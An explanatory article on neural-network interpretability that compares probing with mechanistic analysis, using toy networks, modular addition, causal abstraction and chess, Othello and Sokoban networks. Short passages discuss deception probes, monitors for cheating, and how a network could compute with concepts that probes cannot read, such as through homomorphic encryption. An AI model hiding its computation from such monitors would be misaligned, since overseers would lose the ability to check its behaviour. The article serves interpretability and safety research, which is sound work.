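Suppose a researcher trains a probe *g* on *z*. For each of the four on/off inputs, *z* is the same in both networks, so *g*(*z*) is the same too. The probe's training data, accuracy, selectivity and description length are also identical. A nonlinear probe or a better control task would not distinguish the networks either. In general, if two networks' activations at the probed point, *f*ₐ(*x*) and *f*ᵦ(*x*), are equal for every input *x* in the data, then *g*(*f*ₐ(*x*)) = *g*(*f*ᵦ(*x*)) for every probe *g*.

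Intervening on *z* doesn't reveal how it is computed either. If the layers after *z* are the same in both networks, erasing, steering or swapping *z* has the same effect in both.

A probe's score depends only on its readings, so two networks that produce the same readings get the same score, however much the rest of their activations differ. The argument therefore holds even though two real networks will hardly ever have identical activations.

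Network A always outputs the distance between *a* and *b*, while B's output depends only on their sum, so the two networks can give different outputs for the same input. On (2, 0), A gives 2 and B gives 0. On (0.5, 0.5), A gives 0 and B gives 1. We can predict these differences from the formulas, but not from a probe's score of 100% on *z*.

Setting *h*₂ to zero also makes the two networks fail on different inputs. A no longer detects (0, 1), because *h*₂ was its unit for "*b* without *a*". B still handles that input correctly but gives 2 on (1, 1), because *h*₂ was its correction for a count of two.

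### What a finer probe can add

A probe on the hidden units can distinguish the two networks if it is trained on the right concept. In network A, *h*₁ is 1 when *a* is on and *b* is off, and 0 for the other three inputs, so a linear probe can read "*a* on, *b* off" perfectly. In network B, the hidden units have the values (1, 0) for both of the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), so no probe can tell these inputs apart, and the best possible probe for this concept gets three of the four inputs right. B's *h*₂ encodes "both on" exactly, but no probe can read that concept perfectly from A, because A's hidden units have the same values when both inputs are on as when neither is.

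So probing for finer concepts earlier in the network reveals something about the computation. But someone has to think of the concept "*a* on, *b* off" before probing for it. This is easy with two inputs and much harder in a language model, which may have thousands of possible intermediate concepts.

The finer probe succeeds, but like any probe, it cannot show that the output depends on the value it reads. It also cannot show how the network computes that value. A unit that computed ReLU(*a* − 2*b*) would have the same value as A's *h*₁ on all four on/off inputs, so the probe could not distinguish the two formulas.

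### Two ways to add on a clock

The two networks above are hand-made, so they show only that the problem is possible. For networks that arrive at their methods through training, the best-known evidence comes from Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They trained small transformers to add two numbers from 0 to 58 and give the remainder after dividing by 59. In the two networks they examined most closely, the vectors that the networks had learned for the numbers lay on circles, like the hours on a clock face. On one such circle, the vector for the number *a* is

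*E*ₐ = (cos *wa*, sin *wa*)

where *w* sets the spacing of the numbers. The researchers describe two ways of getting from these circles to the answer.

The Clock algorithm adds the angles of the two numbers, as people do when they work out that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 ends at 1. A network can do this with the identity cos(*wa* + *wb*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*, using attention to perform the multiplication.

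The Pizza algorithm averages the two vectors, which gives the midpoint between two points on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to determine which line, or which pair of opposite pizza slices, the midpoint falls in. This takes absolute values, which ReLU layers can compute easily, instead of multiplication.

For each possible answer *c*, the two algorithms produce these scores:

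- Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))
- Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor in the Pizza score, the midpoint's distance from the centre, makes the algorithm unreliable for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The network compensates by using several circles with different spacings. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the network that seemed to use the Pizza algorithm, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

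A probe for the input numbers would find circles in both networks, and a probe for the answer at the output would be right every time in both, so Zhong and colleagues had to use other evidence. They measured whether small changes to the vectors of *a* and *b* affect an answer's score in the same way, as they should if the network averages the two vectors. The average cosine similarity between the two effects was 0.99 in one network and 0.33 in the other. In the first network, the score of the correct answer also depended strongly on the distance between *a* and *b*. With one circle isolated, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the first network's outputs, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

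Here too, a linear probe at the right point could distinguish the two algorithms, at least in their ideal form. After the Clock has added the angles, its activations contain cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)), so the probe can read the sum. The midpoint in the Pizza algorithm contains only a term that depends on *a* plus a term that depends on *b*. Over all pairs of numbers, no weighted sum of such terms correlates with cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)), so the same kind of probe would fail.

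### One algorithm or two

Other researchers dispute that the trained networks use different algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined two networks published by Zhong and colleagues, one labelled Clock and the other Pizza. They grouped the neurons by the circle each responds to and analysed each group as a whole. In both networks, the inputs formed a filled disc, as expected from the Pizza algorithm, and two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation. If the Clock network had already added the angles at this stage, its inputs should have formed a thin ring. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results. In networks with either kind of attention, neurons usually responded most strongly when *a* and *b* were equal or close together.

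The researchers also prove that the ring cannot occur if each neuron receives the sum of one wave in *a* and one wave in *b*, with certain symmetries between the two. They find that trained networks nearly always fit this description, and conclude that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". A network that places the two number vectors side by side instead of adding them formed a torus. They regard the disc as a flattened version of this torus, and therefore count all these networks as variants of one solution.

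*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. It treats Clock and Pizza as two implementations of a single abstract algorithm. The algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a whole number from 0 to 90 is determined by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. For example, if the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. Similarly, each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and only the correct answer fits all the sets well. The paper compares the two implementations to programs that search a graph in the same order but store their data differently.

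Whether two networks perform the same computation thus depends partly on the level of description. Clock and Pizza are the same at the level of this abstract algorithm but differ at the level of multiplication and absolute values.

The argument about probes matters less in practice if trained networks nearly always learn the same solution, an idea researchers call the universality hypothesis. If it held for a concept, finding that concept in a new network would be good evidence of how the network computes it, because networks would rarely use the alternatives. But someone would first have to reverse-engineer at least one network to find the common solution. Both sides of the dispute over universality relied on gradients, output patterns and groups of neurons, not on concept probes. Their evidence concerns only modular addition, a limitation that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues acknowledge.

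### Strong signals and important ones

A network can compute two concepts equally well even though one is much easier to see in its activations. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses an experiment in which a small network learned to classify lists of zeros and ones in two independent ways. The easy label depended on a simple linear function of the input, and the hard label depended on a highly nonlinear one. The network got both labels right on new inputs, but in the last layer before the output, the easy label explained more than 50% of the variance in the activations and the hard label only about 5%.

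A linear probe trained for the hard label should still succeed at that layer, since the network's last step is itself a linear classifier for each label. Methods that search for the largest variation are more likely to miss the hard label. Principal component analysis separated the inputs clearly by the easy label and hardly at all by the hard one. Even the units that carried information about the hard label usually varied more with the easy one, so a researcher who judged a signal's importance by its strength would have missed half of what the network does.

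Comparisons between networks can be misleading for the same reason. Researchers often compare two networks by checking whether they treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. On this measure, a network trained on both labels looked very similar to one trained only on the easy label. Networks trained only on the hard label did not look particularly similar to each other.

Lampinen and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. First, networks tend to learn simple features first, and features learned early take up more of the activations. The difference became smaller when they trained a network on the hard label first. Second, a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways, each of which discards different information. Their example is "exactly one of two inputs is on", the task of networks A and B. A's hidden units don't distinguish "none on" from "both on", and B's don't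 distinguish the two cases with one input on. Each set of activations lacks information that the other contains, so even a nonlinear function can't convert either into the other.

Lampinen and colleagues also describe a more extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which lets a system compute with encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step produces an encrypted result, which someone with the key could decrypt to get the result of the same step in the original computation. The system carries out the computation exactly, but the scheme is designed so that nobody without the key can read the intermediate values. A system can therefore compute with a concept that no simple probe can read.

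There is no evidence that trained networks encrypt their activations, though it is possible in principle. Lampinen and colleagues point out that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and suggest that similar constraints may push brains and neural networks towards simpler representations. They also stress that studying representations is still useful, because the easy features it finds do affect behaviour. However, such studies may not give a complete account.

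Causal tests solve only part of this problem. Researchers usually intervene on features already found by probing or a similar method, so the tests miss any features that the search missed. A strong intervention on one feature can also mask the effects of others and make that feature look like the only cause. Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend describing the system's behaviour as completely as possible and checking which parts of it the known features fail to explain. In their small network, this check would quickly reveal that something was missing, because the strongest features have no effect on the hard label. A language model does too many things for anyone to list them all.

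### Marr's levels

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that an information-processing system should be understood at three levels. The computational level describes what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level describes how it represents its inputs and outputs, and what procedure turns the inputs into the outputs. The implementational level describes the physical parts that carry out the procedure.

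Networks A and B are the same at the computational level, since both detect whether exactly one input is on. They differ at the algorithmic level, because one compares the inputs and the other counts them. A copy of A with four hidden units instead of two, each contributing half as much to the output, would differ from A only at the implementational level.

A successful probe on *z* provides evidence about the computational level and a small part of the algorithmic one. It shows that the network represents "exactly one is on" and where it does so, but not how the network computes it. Studying smaller parts does not necessarily reveal the procedure either. Even with a list of every neuron's response to every input, we would need further analysis to find the algorithm.

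Neuroscientists have a similar problem, and one way to study it is to test their methods on a machine that people already understand. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording did this with a microprocessor in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* Engineers know exactly how a microprocessor works, so researchers can check the methods' results against a correct answer. Lampinen and colleagues list the study among several in which standard neuroscience analyses of a well-understood system did not give the expected results. Game-playing networks offer part of this advantage, because researchers know the rules of the game exactly, though not the network's method.

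### The case for the concept level

Some researchers think that representations are the right thing to study and that circuits are often the wrong level. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) make this case most directly in *Representation Engineering*. They contrast two views from neuroscience. The Sherringtonian view explains thought by connections between individual neurons, and the Hopfieldian view explains it by patterns of activity across populations of neurons and the spaces these patterns form. Zou and colleagues argue that the first view has explained simple mechanisms well but struggled with complex phenomena, and that interpretability research should learn from the second. They also cite the physicist P. W. Anderson's essay "More Is Different", which argues that complex phenomena cannot simply be explained from the bottom up.

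"Representation Engineering" looks for representations of concepts such as honesty, risk and power-seeking, then uses them to monitor and control the model. A typical experiment shows the model a series of texts, asks how much of the concept each contains, records the activations and fits a linear model to them, usually without labels. Using the representation of honesty to make a model more honest raised its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points. This did not require finding a circuit for honesty.

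Zou and colleagues argue that circuits are unlikely to explain neural networks fully, even in principle. They note that some image networks still work surprisingly well after researchers remove entire layers, and that language models have similar properties. Such networks seem to refine their representations gradually over many layers instead of relying on a fixed chain of components.

If a network still works after losing a layer, that is good evidence against explanations in which every component has one indispensable job, but weaker evidence that its computation can't be explained at all. The network may spread the same operation over many layers or have backup components, as the patching experiments on language models suggest. A correct account of its steps would then be longer and more complicated, but the network would still carry out a sequence of operations to reach its answer.

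We can answer many questions about a network without knowing how it computes a concept. For example, we need to know what *z* represents and how later layers use it to predict how they will react to a change in *z*, but we don't need to know whether network A or network B produced it. We do need to know how the network computes *z* to predict what it will do with the input (2, 0).

### High-level accounts as true explanations

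Researchers who work on causal abstraction take a position between these two. They hold that an account that uses a few high-level variables can be a true explanation of a network, as long as it correctly predicts the effects of interventions. Such an account describes steps but leaves out most of the detail within each one.

Suppose someone proposes this algorithm for the "exactly one" task:

1. Let *X* be true if *a* is on without *b*.
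2. Let *Y* be true if *b* is on without *a*.
3. Answer "yes" if *X* or *Y* is true.

The algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if we can match the algorithm's variables to parts of the network so that changing a variable and changing the matching part always give the same output. It is a causal abstraction of Network A if we match *X* to *h*₁ and *Y* to *h*₂, and count any *z* above 0.5 as "yes". For example, if we run the network on (1, 0) but replace *h*₁ with its value from (0, 1), which is 0, the output becomes "no". The algorithm also outputs "no" when we make the same replacement for *X*.

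Network B fails the test however we match the variables to its hidden layer. Its hidden units have the same values for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so swapping any part of them between the two inputs changes nothing, and the answer stays "yes" when the algorithm predicts "no". The test therefore distinguishes two networks that no probe on *z* could tell apart.

Real networks represent variables across many neurons, so researchers need a function, called an alignment map, that translates activations into variables. Most studies use linear maps, as in distributed alignment search, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task, under a few assumptions. The most important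 are that no layer gives two inputs the same activations and that, at each layer, every possible output can result from some setting of the activations. The theorem does not apply to Network B because its hidden layer gives two inputs the same activations, which transformers seldom if ever do.

Sutter and colleagues also tested how much of this happens in practice by training alignment maps of different complexity and measuring how often a swap changed the network's answer as the algorithm predicts. In a small network that had to compare two pairs of vectors, linear maps matched the expected variables well in early layers but much worse in the third. Nonlinear maps matched them almost perfectly in every layer, so the apparent difference between layers came from the choice of map. With the most complex map, swaps had the predicted effect more than 80% of the time even in a randomly initialised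 network.

The language-model experiments used a task in which the model must fill in the name of the person who receives something. The algorithm had one internal variable, the order in which the names occur. Nonlinear maps reached 100% on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. They also aligned the algorithm with trained models of 31 million and 70 million parameters that had never learned the task.

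In these cases, the alignment map itself must have supplied the solution, as a large probe can when it memorises random labels. Sutter and colleagues say that the old debate about how complex a probe should be now applies to causal abstraction too. A simple map may miss variables that the network stores nonlinearly, while a complex one can find almost any variable anywhere, and they know of no principled way to choose between the two. In their experiments, the results of linear maps followed the model's actual performance during training more closely. They find this suggestive, but say they cannot formally justify preferring linear maps.

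Some causal abstractions can still be informative, because the theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it works on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the complex map failed on the new names. For one of the algorithms they tried on the small network, accuracy stayed at about 50% even with a nonlinear map, probably because the map was still not powerful enough. A high-level account is therefore credible if a simple map supports it, if the map works on inputs that differ in kind from its training data, and if the same procedure fails on a random network. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think that the network stores the variables linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity.

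### When the mechanism matters

Reverse engineering is expensive, so researchers have to decide when a probe is enough. Barez and colleagues consider mechanistic analysis most necessary for these purposes:

- finding intentions that a model's outputs do not reveal, such as deception;
- understanding the mechanism behind a behaviour;
- verifying that a model lacks a capability;
- giving safety guarantees that have to hold beyond the inputs tested.

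A deception probe, for example, can raise an alarm, but researchers then need targeted interventions to find out whether the alarm is false. If the alarm is real, they need a more thorough analysis to understand why the model deceives.

Networks A and B show why such analysis is needed when a guarantee has to cover new inputs. They disagree about (2, 0), but no output test or probe on *z* can reveal this using only the four on/off inputs. If the network will only receive on/off inputs, the disagreement doesn't matter, and a probe is a reasonable choice. Similarly, monitors for cheating work without a known mechanism.

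Verifying that a capability is absent is harder than the list suggests. Barez and colleagues point out that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one, because the tests may not include the right prompt. But they also say that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete and may identify one pathway while missing others that contribute to the same behaviour. An analysis that can miss a pathway cannot prove that none exists, so mechanistic analysis may be necessary for verifying absence but not yet sufficient.

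Mechanistic analysis has other limits. Most methods for finding circuits explain how a model produces a single token, but deception or cheating may unfold over thousands. Sharkey and colleagues cite a study in which circuits approximated a model's average performance on a task well but its behaviour on individual inputs poorly. Even finding the correct mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour, because other components may take over its function when researchers change it. For these reasons, and because mechanistic analysis takes so much computing power and researchers' time, Barez and colleagues recommend it as a complement to less demanding methods. A probe or an odd result in a behavioural test can indicate where mechanistic analysis is worth doing.

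## Game-playing networks studied at both levels

Board games avoid many of the labelling problems that affect probes for truth or deception. A short program can check which squares hold black discs or whether a queen is under attack, so researchers can label as many examples as they need without relying on human judgement. For chess, Othello and the puzzle game Sokoban, researchers have both probed networks for concepts and studied how such networks compute them.

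### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Its neural network evaluates positions and suggests moves, and a search program uses the network's output to explore possible continuations. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tested whether the network alone represents concepts that human players use.

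They took many of their concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose score for a position combines terms for material, mobility, king safety, threats and so on. They added 116 more specific concepts, such as forks, pins and features of the pawn structure. For each numerical concept *c*, they fitted a linear regression to the activations *h* of one layer by minimising

(1/*N*) Σ (*w* · *h* + *b* − *c*)² + λ (Σ |*wᵢ*| + |*b*|)

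where the first sum runs over *N* positions from human games, usually 100,000. Each layer has 16,384 activations, 256 for each square. The penalty on the absolute size of the weights sets most of them to zero, so the probe has to make do with a small share of the activations.

The researchers repeated this for all 20 layers and for versions of the network saved during a million steps of training, then plotted the probe's score against layer and training step. They call this a what-when-where plot, because it shows what concept becomes readable, when in training, and where in the network. As controls, they ran the same regression on the raw input and tried to predict random numbers from the activations.

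The probe for Stockfish's total score did very badly at first, improved rapidly after 16,000 training steps and levelled off at about 128,000. From 64,000 steps onwards, its R² was above 0.75 after ten layers. Whether the opponent threatens checkmate became easier to read from layer to layer. Other concepts, including threats and the balance of material, were easiest to read in an early layer and much harder to read in later ones. The later layers may discard this information after using it, or store it in a nonlinear form. A few concepts, many of them to do with pawns, were barely readable in any layer.

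McGrath and colleagues also looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's score made its largest errors. In 12 of these, the probe gave White a much higher score than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's score doesn't need to account for such a capture, because its search plays exchanges out to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so it is more useful for its network to account for the capture. The probe's largest errors therefore seem to reflect a real difference between the two programs.

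The researchers list several reasons for caution:

- A sparse probe can miss a concept that the network stores at many squares. If the network marks a threatened queen at whichever square the queen occupies, the probe may keep weights only for the most common squares.
- Some concepts include an opinion. Stockfish's "threats" term depends on how much each threat is worth, so a low score may only mean that AlphaZero values threats differently.
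- There is no value of R² above which a concept definitely counts as represented.
- The probe may read something that merely accompanies the concept. Changing the position is an imperfect way to check this, because moving a pinned queen out of danger exposes the king to check and so changes two concepts at once.

They did not intervene on the activations either, so their results are correlations. They suggest that the network looks at least one move ahead, because a probe can read mate threats from its activations. But a network could also detect mate threats by recognising familiar arrangements of pieces, and the probe's score would be the same.

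### Look-ahead in Leela

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tested for look-ahead more directly, though in a different network. Leela Chess Zero is similar to AlphaZero, but the version they studied is a transformer with 15 layers and one token per board square. They switched off its search program, so any look-ahead had to happen within a single pass through the network.

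The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles that have only one winning move, and kept the 22,500 or so that the chess network Leela solved but a smaller version of it did not. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If Leela finds the knight move by looking ahead, it should represent the rook move somewhere, and the researchers guessed it would do so at h4, the square where the rook lands.

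To test this, they used activation patching, replacing the activations at one square and layer at a time with those from a slightly altered position. They chose alterations that changed Leela's preferred move but made little difference to the smaller network, since simple cues would probably affect both networks. At layer 10, patching the third move's landing square lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The first move's landing square and the altered square also matter at some layers, as expected. Patching the most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

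They also found some of the components involved. One attention head in layer 12 often moves information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. It has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. Zeroing the weight that connects these two squares lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095 together.

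Other heads connect squares that are one move apart for a particular piece. Of the network's 360 heads, the researchers identified 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. When the third move was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from reading its destination square, and they did the same for knights and bishops. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The heads seem to compute what the piece could do from its new square, such as give checkmate.

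Only then did the researchers build a probe, and they modelled it on the head in layer 12. Leaving out a constant, it predicts the landing square of the third move as follows:

P(square *y*) = exp((*U h*ᵧ) · (*V h*ₜ)) / Σₖ exp((*U h*ₖ) · (*V h*ₜ))

Here *t* is the landing square of the first move, *k* runs over all 64 squares, and *U* and *V* are learned matrices. An attention head compares pairs of squares in the same way. The probe was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for a probe on a randomly initialised Leela. An ordinary linear probe would have needed a separate direction for every possible move. Researchers would have had little reason to try this more unusual design without first studying the head.

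The 92% applies only to puzzles that Leela solves and that have a single best continuation. Many of these are sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% in the original collection. The evidence for look-ahead was weaker in the other selected puzzles. Jenner and colleagues also say they can't describe the algorithm precisely and didn't test whether Leela compares several lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that Leela does consider more than one line and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this depends heavily on the position.

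### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "A4", without the rules or any picture of the board. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on championship games.

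The researchers then probed for whether each square was black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error at any layer.

| Network | Illegal moves predicted | Error, linear probe | Error, nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 93.29% | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 5.17% | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 0.01% | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Memorising games cannot explain the low rate of illegal moves. Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. The network trained on the remaining games still had an illegal-move rate of only 0.02% on the full range of games.

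To test whether the network uses its representation of the board, the researchers changed its activations until the nonlinear probe classified one disc as a different colour. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the changed board, counting both missing legal moves and extra illegal ones. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 with unchanged activations. The method worked just as well for boards that no legal game can reach, averaging 0.06 errors compared with 2.59.

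Because linear probes had done so badly, Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was nonlinear. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then found that linear probes succeed when the labels are "mine" and "yours" from the perspective of the player to move.

Colour is difficult for a linear probe because it depends on ownership and on whose turn it is:

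| Disc | Player to move | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| mine | Black | black |
| yours | Black | white |
| mine | White | white |
| yours | White | black |

A disc is black if it belongs to the player to move and Black is to move, or if it belongs to the opponent and White is to move. A small nonlinear probe can compute colour from these two facts, but a linear probe cannot. The nonlinear probe's success was therefore good evidence that the network represents the board, but the probe itself probably did the last step of converting ownership to colour.

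The new directions also made interventions simpler. Adding a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream changed the ownership of a disc with 0.10 errors per position, about as few as with the earlier method. Adding the "empty" direction removed a disc with 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for the earlier method.

A linear direction also helps researchers trace a computation. The residual stream is a sum of component outputs, so researchers can calculate how much each component contributes along the direction. Nanda and colleagues used this to find how the network identifies empty squares. Attention heads in the first layer copy information about which moves have been played, and their output points roughly opposite to the "empty" direction, with an average cosine of −0.86. A probe distinguished empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy before these heads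 and 98.9% after them.

From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves were often readable at an earlier layer than the complete board, which does not fit the idea that the network first computes the board and then the legal moves. Changing the board representation in these late positions still changed the predictions, so the network was still using it. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several circuits for the task, and that a simpler one may be enough when few squares are empty.

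### A collection of local rules

Othello-GPT can't keep track of the board as a person would, by updating it after each move, because a game can last 60 moves and the network has only eight layers. In 2024, researchers who studied how it does track the board concluded that it probably relies on many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board.

They traced one such rule to a neuron in the network's second layer. If the last move was A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, the neuron pushes the representations of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours", because discs the previous player has just captured belong to the next player's opponent. The neuron's activation doesn't depend on who owned the discs on B4 and C4, so it sometimes fires when it shouldn't, and later layers have to correct the result. It also doesn't respond to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board, whereas a general rule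 for capturing discs would apply anywhere.

The network seems to find legal moves in a similar way. In total, 1,036 patterns of discs make a move legal, between 15 and 18 for each square. The researchers found 610 neurons that detect groups of these patterns with an F1 score above 0.99. Removing such neurons from layers in the second half of the network, except the last layer, slightly lowered the probability of the corresponding moves. Removing them from the last layer raised the probability by 15% on average. The last-layer neurons may lower these probabilities to spread the network's predictions evenly, since all legal moves were equally likely in the training data.

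The researchers described this as their best guess and could not rule out that the network also has a more compact algorithm. But their evidence makes it harder to answer Li and colleagues' question of whether Othello-GPT has a "world model" or only a store of correlations. The network represents the board and uses that representation, but it seems to build it from rules that are individually unreliable. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the evidence for board representations to seven language models, with accuracies of up to 99%, but high accuracy cannot show whether those models also use local rules.

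### Planned moves in Sokoban

In Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each one is on a target. It can't pull them, so pushing a box into the wrong corner makes the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent network that learned to solve these puzzles from rewards alone, without being given a planning procedure or a simulator of the game. The network runs each of its three layers three times before every move, and each layer stores 32 numbers for every square.

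The researchers took their labels from what the agent later did. For each square, one label gave the direction in which the agent would next push a box off the square, or "never". The other gave the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. A probe for one square used only the 32 activations stored for that square, yet it predicted the labels far better than a probe on the raw input. Adding the activations for neighbouring squares hardly helped.

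When drawn as arrows on the board, the probes' predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In many examples, the routes grew both forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network replaced routes that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the predictions became more accurate during the wait, as one would expect if the agent was still improving its plan.

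To test whether the plans affect behaviour, the researchers designed levels with a short and a long route. They added the probe's "never" direction to squares on the short route and the appropriate arrow at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route.

| Layer | Agent's route: probe directions | Agent's route: random directions | Box's route: probe directions | Box's route: random directions |
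|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random directions of similar length worked surprisingly often in some cases, and their success varied widely between the five sets tried, so the comparison for boxes in the first layer is fairly weak. The other results are good evidence that the agent acts on the plans. But Bush and colleagues described the search mainly by watching how the arrows changed, and did not identify the weights that make the agent extend or abandon a route.

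### How the Sokoban network builds a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked for those weights in another network of the same design. They could read the plan without a probe, because many of the network's 96 channels directly represent movement in a particular direction. Each channel holds one number for every square, and a high value in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

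They classed 59 of the channels as path channels. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Doing the same to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

Editing the channels also changed the agent's next move more reliably than editing along the directions of earlier probes. For the agent's own movement, the success rate was 53.2% with the channels and 20.7% with the probe. For box movement, the rates were 86.3% and 82.5%, a difference about as large as the uncertainty. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes had also given weight to channels that correlate with the plan but don't produce it.

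With the channels identified, they could read much of the algorithm from the weights between them. These weights form small grids, called kernels, which the network applies in the same way at every square. The network builds a plan as follows:

1. Kernels that respond to the input activate path channels next to the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. Plan extension kernels copy the activation to the next square along the route, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Separate, weaker kernels make the route turn a corner.
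3. Targets and obstacles contribute negative values, which stop the route from going further.
4. If a route runs into a wall, the extension kernels carry the negative value back along it. This weakens the route until an alternative can take over.
5. Where two short-term plans disagree about the direction from a square, their channels suppress each other and the stronger one wins.

The researchers tested several of these steps separately. In one level, they forced the values at a wall to be positive, and the network planned a route straight through the wall. In another, they removed the connections by which "down" and "right" suppress each other, and both routes stayed active.

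The two-way search and the abandoned routes that the arrows illustrated come from the same few kernels, which handle positive and negative values alike. The account is incomplete because 21 channels have no clear interpretation. The researchers analysed one network in detail, but found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four others.

### What each account predicts about failures

Probing can sometimes reveal a network's weaknesses without explaining its computation. McGrath and colleagues used Stockfish's concepts to predict AlphaZero's evaluation at different stages of training. Material began to matter after about 16,000 steps, while king safety, threats and mobility became important only from about 32,000. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, studied games between versions of the network before he saw these results. He thought the 16,000-step version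 often misjudged material in complicated positions and the 32,000-step version underestimated attacks on its king. The concepts therefore roughly indicated what kind of mistake the network would make, but not when it would make it.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles that Leela "forgets", where the network seems to reach the solution partway through its computation and then abandon it. The paper repeats the tests of Jenner and colleagues on these puzzles to find out whether look-ahead breaks down or something else overrides it. Its subtitle, "Learned Priors Override Look-Ahead", points to the second explanation. The earlier evidence for look-ahead suggests that Leela would fail when the winning idea lies too many moves ahead. If learned priors can also override look-ahead, predicting Leela's failures requires knowing about those priors too, because someone who knew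 only about look-ahead would expect Leela to solve these puzzles.

The finer account changes the prediction more clearly for Othello-GPT. If the network applied one general rule for capturing discs, we would have little reason to expect it to fail on one part of the board and not another. If it adds up local rules, we should expect occasional illegal moves in unusual positions where several rules misfire and the later layers do not fully correct them. It might also handle an arrangement well in one corner but make an error when the same arrangement is shifted by a square. The researchers who found the local rules suggested that these rules might explain the network's 0.01% rate of illegal moves, but left checking where those errors occur to future work.

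Sokoban is the only one of these games in which researchers used the mechanism both to explain a failure and to repair it. The network was trained on 10×10 boards, counting the outer walls, and fails on a 16×16 level with a long zigzag route. The length of the route could be a problem because activation fades from square to square. In a simplified calculation, if an extension kernel passes on 75% of a square's activation to the next square, only about 6% is left after ten squares. Multiplying the kernel by 1.2 raises the share passed on to 90%, which leaves about 35%. In the real network, other parts of each layer also affect the activations. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels by 1.2, the network solved the zigzag level and similar ones up to 25×25. With a factor of 1.4, it solved a 40×40 level. The original output layer fits only one board size, so for these tests they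 replaced it with a small probe that reads the next move from the last layer.

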